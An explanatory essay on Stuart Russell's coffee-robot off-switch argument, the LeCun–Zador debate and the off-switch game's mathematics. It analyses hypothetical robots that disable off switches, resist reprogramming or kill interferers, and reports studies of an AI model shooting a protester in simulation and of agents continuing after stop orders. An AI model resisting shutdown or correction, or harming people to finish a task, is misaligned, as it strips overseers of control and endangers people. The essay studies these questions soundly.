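# Stuart Russell's "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" and its robot that protects its off switch

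## What the 2016 article says and how it was received

*Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* is a two-page article on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that Stuart Russell wrote for the June 2016 issue of Scientific American. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He argues in the article that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch, because it could not fetch coffee once switched off. He also argues that a machine unsure of what people want would have reason to leave the switch alone. That November, he and three Berkeley colleagues published a mathematical model of the second argument, and in 2019 he publicly debated the first with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

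### Good at the wrong thing

Russell begins by writing that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered animals would probably be wishing they had not. The comparison gives a reason for unease but doesn't explain how a machine smarter than its makers would come to harm them. Russell's explanation is that an AI system could turn out to be "incredibly good" at bringing about something that people do not actually want. He dismisses as "just silly" the Hollywood scenario in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil.

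Engineers usually give such systems a fixed objective, a goal that the machine treats as complete and correct. Navigation software, for example, may look for the quickest route. If that route runs past a school just as the children come out, the software sends the driver there, because nobody included children in the objective. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, called this approach the "standard model" of AI and warned that it will become untenable in real-world use because it is so hard to specify an objective completely and correctly.

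Mathematically, the objective is usually a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is for someone. If a cup of coffee is worth 10 to you and no coffee is worth 0, a trip to the café with a 90 percent chance of getting you coffee has an expected utility of 9, the probability-weighted average. Value alignment means making a machine's objective match what people want. Russell's example of getting it wrong is a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't realize that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value.

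The worry is much older than the article, and Russell quotes Norbert Wiener's statement of it. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. Russell's quotation omits a clause explaining that people cannot interfere because the action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it is over. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and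 receives it as consolation money for his son's death. Russell makes the same point more lightly, saying that people who get three wishes from a genie often use the third to undo the first two.

The owner of Wiener's factory could stop the line at any moment if he knew that he should. Russell's coffee robot adds a second obstacle because the machine itself may resist being stopped. Russell asks the reader to imagine a robot sent out "with the sole directive of fetching coffee". Switching it off on the way would reduce its chance of delivering the coffee to zero, so preventing this counts as an improvement by the only measure the robot has. Russell concludes that it would have a strong incentive to ensure success by disabling the switch "or even exterminating anyone who might interfere with its mission". The robot needs neither a programmed survival instinct nor fear to have this incentive.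 Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one pursued only because it helps to achieve another goal. The strength of the incentive must depend on matters that the two-page article leaves out, such as how likely an interruption is and what the robot would lose by tampering with the switch.

Some researchers hoped to avoid the contest by sealing a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) behind a kind of firewall and letting it only answer questions. Russell objects that nobody has invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. The plan also means giving up on superintelligent robots, which have to act in the world to be useful. In the slides of an earlier lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, but not in the article, he also questioned whether a superintelligent question-answerer is possible without an agent inside it that directs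 its computations. If it is not, the sealed machine would still contain something that pursues goals.

### The three principles

Russell's alternative is to change the machine's purpose. He sets out three principles for designers, which he has worded in different ways. One version comes from a talk he gave in Berkeley on May 27, 2016, within weeks of the article, with slides titled *AI: The Story So Far*. Another is in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

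| Scientific American, June 2016 | Russell's talk, May 2016 | *Human Compatible*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "The machine's purpose must be to maximize the realization of human values." | "The robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of human values" | "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." |
| "The machine must be initially uncertain about what those human values are." | "The robot is initially uncertain about what those values are" | "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." |
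| "The machine must be able to learn about human values", and to do so "by observing the choices that we humans make." | "The best source of information about human values is human behavior" | "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." |

The book stays close to the talk, except that it replaces "values" with "preferences" throughout. "Values" can suggest a code of ethics to install in a machine. In the book, Russell uses "preferences" for everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so a liking for strong coffee counts along with a belief in justice. He makes two points only in the magazine version. Under the first principle, he adds that the machine pursues nothing for its own sake and has no built-in goal of keeping itself safe. Under the second, he adds that it may never become completely certain what human values are.

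The first two principles together are meant to solve the problem of the off switch. A robot might be about to grind the last of the coffee beans when its owner, who is saving them for guests, reaches for the switch. If the robot had the fixed objective of making coffee, it would treat the owner's hand as an obstacle. A robot that follows the principles is trying to do what is good for the owner but is uncertain what that is, so it treats the hand as evidence that grinding the beans is a mistake. Being switched off then serves its purpose better than carrying on. Russell says that the robot has "a positive incentive to keep the off switch intact", and that this incentive comes directly from its uncertainty. Wiener had doubted that such a machine was possible. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together" when comparing intelligent machines with slaves.

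Russell's reasoning assumes that the human presses the switch to prevent something contrary to human values, which he states only in passing. A few paragraphs later he describes humans as "irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed". The article does not reconcile the two remarks, and much of the later research concerns how well the argument holds when the person at the switch makes mistakes.

### Learning what people value

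Russell draws on inverse reinforcement learning for the third principle. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine works out how to behave to earn it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behavior and infers the reward, meaning what that person values. Somebody who gets up ten minutes early every day to grind fresh beans, despite having instant coffee in the cupboard, shows an observer roughly how much sleep they will give up for fresh coffee. Russell describes the field as in its infancy but says some practical algorithms already exist.

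Russell acknowledges that people's actions do not always reflect their values, partly because people have limited powers of computation. A chess player who blunders, for example, did not want to lose. People also differ, so the machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Russell adds that some humans are "just plain evil" and that the machine should neither help nor emulate them. The three principles alone do not seem enough to ensure this, since a machine that learns only from human choices needs another rule for deciding whose choices to discount.

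Still, Russell expects machines to learn enough about human values to pose no threat to the species. They will be able to learn from an enormous written and filmed record of people doing things and other people reacting. Manufacturers will also have a financial incentive, because a single robot that cooked a cat would put the domestic robot industry out of business. This commercial argument is strongest for failures that customers can see and punish, and weaker for a machine that can stop people from correcting it.

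### Where the argument and its slogan came from

Much of this was already in an essay that Russell wrote in 2015 for Edge, a website that publishes short pieces by scientists and other thinkers. He complained that AI researchers treat the utility function as given from outside, and then blame the function when a machine does something stupid. He pointed out that when a person does something stupid, we blame the person. The essay also has a different version of the morning coffee example, in which a robot watches its owner make coffee and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances. Neither robot comes to want a drink itself. Russell also mentions the economic incentives, the weak-willed humans and the large amount of evidence about human conduct.

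In the essay, Russell proposed giving a machine "very broad priors over what human values might be", a prior being the set of probabilities the machine starts from before it sees any evidence. He expected a machine with these priors and an aversion to risk to consult people at length before doing anything serious. The essay does not include an off switch. In the article, he drops the risk aversion and uses uncertainty for a more specific purpose, which is to give the machine a reason to accept being stopped.

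Formal work on the off switch was under way at about the same time. The program of the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) co-hosted in Berkeley, lists a talk by Russell on May 27 and one on the off switch by Dylan Hadfield-Menell on June 8. Hadfield-Menell became the first author of the off-switch paper.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, mistakenly credits the article with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which has since become the best-known summary of the argument. The line does not appear in the text on the magazine's website, where the closest wording is that a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead". Russell's slides for the May talk come closer: "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". The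 slogan was in its final form by January 2017, when it appeared on Russell's slides (2017) for a Future of Life Institute conference. That year he also presented it as the takeaway from his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. The idea was therefore in the article, but the wording probably developed in his talks.

### Early reception

The article seems to have caused little controversy when it came out. Scientific American's *Readers Respond to the June 2016 Issue* has letters on self-driving cars, tool use by fish, gun suicides and death row, but none about Russell's article. One reader responded to the issue's other article on AI, by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and objected that neural networks were a long way from recognizing the word "the" in any typeface and at any angle, as a person can. These letters are weak evidence of what readers thought, since an editor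 selected them.

Russell did get into an argument about the same worry that autumn, but over a different article. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey that asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 respondents expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent thought it would never arrive.

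Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he objected to the use of his answer as evidence that he was not worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive but had drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Their criticism of the survey seems right, since a respondent can think superintelligence is both distant and dangerous. In a response dated November 2, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous comment that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work he was criticizing, to Donald Trump. He still maintained that claims about AI risk need data. Neither side mentioned the Scientific American article.

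Russell closed the article with replies to researchers who dismissed the problem. He answered those who would simply switch a dangerous machine off by saying that a superintelligent machine would surely think of that. He answered those who said superintelligence would never happen with a story from physics, which he and Allan Dafoe used again in their reply to Etzioni. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked to the atom for a source of power was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good answer to anyone who is certain that a technology is impossible, but is not evidence that superintelligence is coming. In an earlier comment on Edge, which CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reported, Russell had asked only for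 "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

Russell estimated in the article that there were "probably decades" to plan for superintelligent machines, consistent with his answer to Etzioni. Forecasts have since become much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. These estimates could well change again, since less than three months earlier even the most bullish of them gave only a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029. If the new dates hold, there will have been less than twelve years to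 plan, rather than the decades Russell expected.

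## Would a coffee robot protect its off switch?

Russell's conclusion that the robot will protect its off switch follows from four premises, provided the robot always takes the action that best serves its objective. The robot has one fixed objective, which is to fetch coffee. It will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. It can foresee this and has some means of preventing it. Nothing else it values weighs against using those means.

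Many machines do not fit the description. A robot vacuum cleaner has a task and a power button, but its software contains no model of what happens to the task when someone presses the button. A more intelligent machine would have that foresight, but it would not necessarily see a reason to leave the button alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued something close to the opposite, that a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine may well understand those problems but has no reason to avoid them if its objective leaves them out. A coffee robot could know that its owner would be furious to find the switch disabled, but this would matter to it only if it affected the coffee.

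### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the general claim about self-preservation before Russell's article, in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume the following February. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

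Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. He introduced it in his *AGI-08 Talk*, given in Memphis in March 2008. The previous speaker had ended a lecture on military robots by supposing that some of the audience would rather be hearing about chess machines, and Omohundro replied that chess machines could be harmful too. He explained why in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). A robot that values only winning chess games gives a very low utility to any future in which someone has unplugged it, so it has reason to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

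In January 2016, five months before Russell's article, Omohundro put the argument in one sentence: if being turned off means playing no chess, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He added that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained this to friends, but that adults at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

Russell replaced Omohundro's chess robot with a coffee robot and proposed making the machine uncertain about its objective. Omohundro had instead wanted designers to add "prosocial" terms to the utility function and governments to back them up with laws and enforcement, which is quite close to what Russell's opponents recommended in 2019.

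### A 1 percent chance of losing the coffee

Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot and no coffee is worth 0, and there is a 0.01 chance that someone switches it off before it delivers the cup. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it can disable the switch without losing any utility, and nothing else can go wrong, it is certain to deliver the coffee and its expected utility is 1. The gain is only 0.01, but a robot that maximizes expected utility will disable the switch for any gain, however small.

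Russell described much the same case on Facebook in 2019. He used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee necessarily includes pressing the button.

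In both versions, the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch. Suppose instead that disabling it reduces the robot's payoff by *c*, measured in the same units as the coffee. The reduction might come from a risk of damage or from a penalty that the designers wrote into the objective. Disabling the switch now yields 1 − *c* and leaving it alone yields 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone if *c* is greater than 0.01. More generally, for a task worth *V* and a probability *p* of being switched off, the robot leaves the switch alone when *c* is greater than *p* × *V*.

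| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent chance of switch-off, no cost | 0.99 | 1 | Disables it |
| 1 percent chance, cost of 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Disables it |
| 1 percent chance, cost of 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leaves it alone |
| 10 percent chance, cost of 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Disables it |
| Coffee already delivered, cost of 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | Leaves it alone |

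A penalty of 0.05 protects the switch when the owner is unlikely to use it, but fails when the chance rises to 10 percent. An owner is most likely to reach for the switch when the robot is doing something wrong, so the penalty may be too small when the switch is needed.

### The objections of LeCun and Zador

Zador and LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's website in September 2019. LeCun posted a link on Facebook, and Russell, Yoshua Bengio and several others joined the argument in the comments. Ben Pace preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell had earlier told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false", and LeCun complained in the thread that Russell had called him stupid.

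The article's main argument was about evolution. Zador and LeCun wrote that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They pointed out that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely solitary lives and the females do not seek dominance.

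Russell could accept all of this and keep his conclusion, because the calculation above gives value only to coffee, not to survival. LeCun's better reply in the thread was that instrumental goals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired ones. An incentive of 0.01 is weak, and it might never affect the behavior of an animal with many competing drives. But the coffee robot has only one objective, so even a weak incentive determines what it does.

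LeCun also pointed out that the robot's wish to preserve itself disappears once it has brought the coffee, so you can then turn it off. He is right about a single cup, as the last row of the table shows. But the owner may want to stop the robot before it gets back, and most useful machines have jobs that continue. Suppose the robot has to bring one cup every morning for a year, and there is a 1 percent chance that its owner will switch it off for good before the first. Leaving the switch alone then loses an average of 3.65 cups, so the robot would disable the switch unless the penalty for doing so were worth more than that.

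Zador doubted that attacking people would ever be the best plan, because unless the robot is omnipotent, people might retaliate or build armed "protector robots" to stop it. If an attack carries a 5 percent chance that someone destroys the robot before it can deliver the coffee, attacking gives it at most a 95 percent chance of delivering it, and the robot does better to accept the 1 percent risk of being switched off. Russell replied that he had defined a case in which attacking carried no penalty, and that Zador's objection was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador answered that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could say 642 and −638, but it would not be a natural choice.

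Nine years earlier, Carl Shulman had argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, would also have less motive to try, since it would have to weigh conflict against what it could gain by cooperating. This is a good reason to expect caution from machines that people can beat. It gets weaker as machines become more capable, and Russell was writing about machines more capable than people.

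A robot would also risk retaliation mainly if it used violence. Zador suggested that even an omnipotent robot would be unlikely to kill people to survive, because it would have many other options, such as putting an "impenetrable forcefield" around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

LeCun was more confident that people could win a fight. He wrote that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. A second machine designed only to neutralize it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, he argued, because specialized machines beat general ones. Russell found the idea of armed protectors "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the defenders could also have badly chosen objectives, and would already be armed. LeCun said he had in mind something like a police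 force with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

### Safeguards and corrections

LeCun's main answer was that designers would never build such a robot. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the calculation, a safeguard is a penalty that the designers choose. If they subtract 1,000 for harming a person, the robot will not attack anyone for the sake of a coffee. But if they forget to subtract anything for a force field, the robot again compares 1 with 0.99. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

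Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who shared much of LeCun's optimism, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, and gave the example of social media software that selects posts to maximize clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said that this supported his point. Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, and by then had applied it to a system that reached billions of people for hours a day. The example shows that capable engineers can give a powerful system a bad objective, but not that a machine will resist correction, since the software did nothing to stop Facebook from changing the objective.

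More recent evidence suggests that safeguards vary considerably between AI models. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put leading models in control of a simulated robot whose only task was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. GPT-5.6 also shot a man who was beating a worker, in a scene unrelated to the delivery, so protecting its errand does not explain all its shootings. Even so, a designer could not assume that a robot controlled by an AI model would not shoot people.

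LeCun expected people to add any safeguards that turned out to be missing. Societies shape children's behavior through teaching and adults' behavior through laws, he wrote, and machines should be easier to shape because engineers can edit their objectives directly. Omohundro had already explained why a machine might resist this. His chess robot would object to being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a coffee robot's owner will reprogram it to fetch tea. Measured in coffee, the robot's expected utility is 0.99 if it doesn't interfere and 1 if it prevents the change. People's ability to correct a machine therefore depends on its incentives, as does their ability to switch it off, at least once the machine can interfere.

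Russell's other example was the fossil fuel industry. LeCun had written that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed, and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He said that people created corporations to maximize profit, and that the oil companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. The example shows that an organization with a fixed objective can become too powerful for others to correct. It is weaker evidence about how hard it is to correct a machine, since a corporation consists of people who can lobby and vote. LeCun thought such problems belonged to law and economics and had nothing to do with AI as such.

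Bengio thought the disagreement came down to whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and what they actually want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. The figure was Bengio's own illustration, but it shows how the two sides could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether a 0.1 percent risk is acceptable when everyone could be lost. Bengio also worried that one person might release a dangerous system through stupidity or greed, even if everybody else knew how to build a safe one.

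Zador accepted much of this summary. He agreed that value alignment was important and unsolved, but thought that killer robots distracted people from more serious issues. LeCun then listed points he hoped were common ground. One was that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. He said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody can change.

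LeCun also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then carried out its task without using that objective, so it could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned. The claim about autonomy is out of date, because AI agents now work through long programming tasks by themselves. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents occasionally kept working after an instruction to stop. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reported that resistance among earlier models disappeared once their instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task.

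### A robot with more than one goal

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the general argument that machines with almost any goal will resist being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have many goals, and that what helps with one may harm the others. Staying switched on helps the robot fetch coffee, but if the robot also values respecting people's wishes, resisting its owner may leave it worse off overall.

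Suppose the robot still gives the coffee a value of 1, and gives a value of 0.2 to respecting its owner's wish to be able to switch it off. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.99 + 0.2 = 1.19 and disabling it is worth 1, so the robot leaves it alone. The 0.2 works like the cost *c*, but unlike a penalty for violence, it also counts against building a force field, since that would go against the owner's wishes too.

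Thorstad objects that the usual argument does not establish what goals machines will have or how much weight each will carry, and so does not show that they are likely to resist. That seems correct, but the same gap should worry anyone who finds his objection reassuring, because a machine can give some weight to its owner's wishes and still disable its off switch. With a 30 percent chance of being switched off, the robot in this example gets 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 by leaving the switch alone and 1 by disabling it.

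Thorstad also questions the step from resisting shutdown to catastrophe. A robot that guards its off switch so that it can fetch coffee might be a nuisance or worse, but to argue that machines could cause human extinction, one has to show that they would resist shutdown even when their own actions were about to cause it. Extinction would badly set back many goals. For example, an AI system that runs a chain of cafés for profit would lose its customers. Thorstad says one would therefore have to assume that machines do not value things like human welfare for their own sake, or that their other goals often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe. He calls these strong premises and says they do not follow from the usefulness of staying switched on.

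Russell supports something like the first of these premises by arguing that designers working with fixed objectives will leave out things people care about. But an objective can leave out many of those things and still include human survival, and the coffee example cannot show how often the omissions will be fatal. Thorstad compares the situation to owning a dog. He writes that his dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". The comparison is only partly comforting, because people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs that are safe to live with.

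## The off-switch game: why uncertainty gives a reason to defer

Penalties and competing goals protect an off switch only if the designers get the weights right. Russell's alternative was a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. By the month his article came out, he and his colleagues had begun to work out mathematically when such a robot would leave its off switch alone. In *The Off Switch*, the slides for his June 2016 talk, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that people build an off switch because they don't yet know whether they will want to use it. A robot with a fixed objective is committed in advance either to resisting shutdown, if it does better by staying on, or to shutting itself down, if it does better switched off, which makes it useless.

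Hadfield-Menell, who was Russell's PhD student, told fellow researcher Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that Russell kept meeting people who thought they could simply turn a dangerous machine off. The talk's abstract in MIRI's program already contains the main results. The paper followed in November, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published it in 2017 in the proceedings of IJCAI, a major AI conference.

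### The assistance game

The paper builds on a more general model that the same four researchers had introduced earlier in 2016, which they now call an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what she wants, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility.

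Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person a robot learns from behaves as if nobody were watching. But making coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to teach the robot how, and she might do better to slow down and show it where she keeps the spare beans.

Because both players gain from the same outcomes, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she makes two paperclips, the robot infers that she prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total value of 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she has little preference, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51.

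### Three moves

The off-switch game keeps the shared reward and the robot's uncertainty but lasts only one round. The robot from earlier is about to grind the last of the coffee beans, and it has three options. It can act directly, which includes any way of bypassing its owner, such as disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer to her by telling her what it plans to do and waiting for her to allow the plan or switch the robot off. If *U* is the utility to her of grinding the beans, the payoffs are as follows.

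| Robot's move | If she would allow it | If she would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | *U* | *U* |
| Defer | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she would like coffee now, in which case grinding the beans is worth +10, and a 20 percent chance that she is saving the beans for guests, in which case grinding them is worth −20. Acting directly has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Switching itself off yields 0, so if these were the only options, the robot would grind the beans.

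In this model, a rational human allows the action exactly when it is good for her. If the robot defers to her, it gets 10 when she wants coffee and 0 when she doesn't, so the expected value of deferring is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The incentive to defer, Δ, is this value minus that of the best alternative, or 8 − 4 = 4. This equals the expected harm she prevents, a 20 percent chance of losing 20.

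For the general formula, let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for the expected value. Then

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

With a rational human, π(*U*) is 1 when *U* is zero or more and 0 when it is negative. Compared with acting directly, deferring to her avoids the expected loss from bad actions. Compared with the robot switching itself off, deferring gains the expected benefit of good ones. Neither amount can be negative, and Δ is the smaller of the two, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive and deferring is strictly best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this result Theorem 1.

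The theorem also covers beliefs that range over many values. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which a robot assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking yields 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, asking yields 40.5 and booking without asking yields 40.

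So even a confident robot has a reason to defer, though a weak one. A robot that is 99 percent sure about the beans has a Δ of only 0.2. The model assumes that asking has no downside, but if asking would make the owner worse off by more than 0.2, say by waking her up, the robot would go ahead without asking.

### Information that the robot cannot ignore

On the conference slide with the coffee slogan, Russell (2017) compared the theorem to the "non-negative value of information". In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximizes expected utility and is certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability, because they can still do whatever they would have done without it. If the bean robot could find out for free whether guests were coming, it would grind the beans only when none were, and its expected utility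 would rise from 4 to 8, just as it does when the robot defers to a rational human.

The comparison no longer holds when the human can be wrong, because a robot that defers has to accept her decision. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time. A robot that asked her and then decided for itself would grind the beans even after a no, since it would still expect to gain more than it lost. Asking would therefore leave its expected utility at 4. A robot that defers has to stop when she says no, so its expected utility falls to 3.2.

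### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, whether or not she wants the coffee. She then allows the grinding with probability 1 − *q* when it is good for her and with probability *q* when it is bad. Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.2 × 20 × *q*, which simplifies to 8 − 12*q*. Acting directly still yields 4, so the robot defers only if *q* is below 1/3.

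The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with:

| Robot's probability that grinding is good | Act directly | Defer to a rational human | Δ with a rational human | Robot defers if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 percent | about 0 | 6.7 | about 6.7 | about 50 percent of the time |
| 80 percent | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33 percent |
| 95 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5 percent |
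| 99 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any error makes it act directly |

If a robot is certain that its action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting directly and 10 × (1 − *q*) by deferring to a human who errs with probability *q*, so any chance of human error makes it bypass her. If it is certain that the action is worth −20, it switches itself off, because that yields 0 and deferring yields −20*q*. The formulas for these two cases are swapped in the off-switch paper, but its conclusion is correct. Even a robot whose only goal is its owner's good can therefore stop her from switching it off, much as the coffee robot does, if it is sure it knows what is good for her.

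A robot would sometimes be right to withhold its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the child an obvious way of shutting the car down. The car can be nearly certain that it should drive safely to the school, and a toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with its driving. They add that the same argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because what matters is the passenger's ability to judge the driving.

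The robot has to rely on its own estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. If the owner errs 5 percent of the time but the bean robot estimates 40 percent, it grinds the beans without asking, which yields 4 when deferring would have yielded 7.4. A machine that mistakes a competent adult for someone with a toddler's judgment makes the same calculation as the car and also takes the decision away from the adult. Filan told Hadfield-Menell that this "calculated deference" made him nervous, because the machine could be wrong about what he wanted. He would have preferred a robot that obeys even when it thinks the order is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that a self-driving car should not always wait for its driver, who might still be working out what was happening on the road.

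The kind of mistake matters too. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. The robot then needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the human chooses correctly in each case. It follows from their definitions that deferring beats acting directly when the expected harm she prevents is greater than the expected benefit she blocks. It beats switching off when the expected benefit she lets through is greater than the expected harm she lets through. (They print a different condition for acting directly, but it does not follow from their definitions, and no robot could ever meet it.)

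Suppose the owner always stops the robot when she is saving the beans, but also stops it by mistake 40 percent of the time when she would have liked coffee. Her stops prevent an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4 and block an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2, so the robot defers. If she stops it by mistake 60 percent of the time, the blocked benefit rises to 4.8 and the robot acts without asking. If she approves everything, she blocks no benefit, so the robot loses nothing by asking her. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass people only if they stop it by mistake too often.

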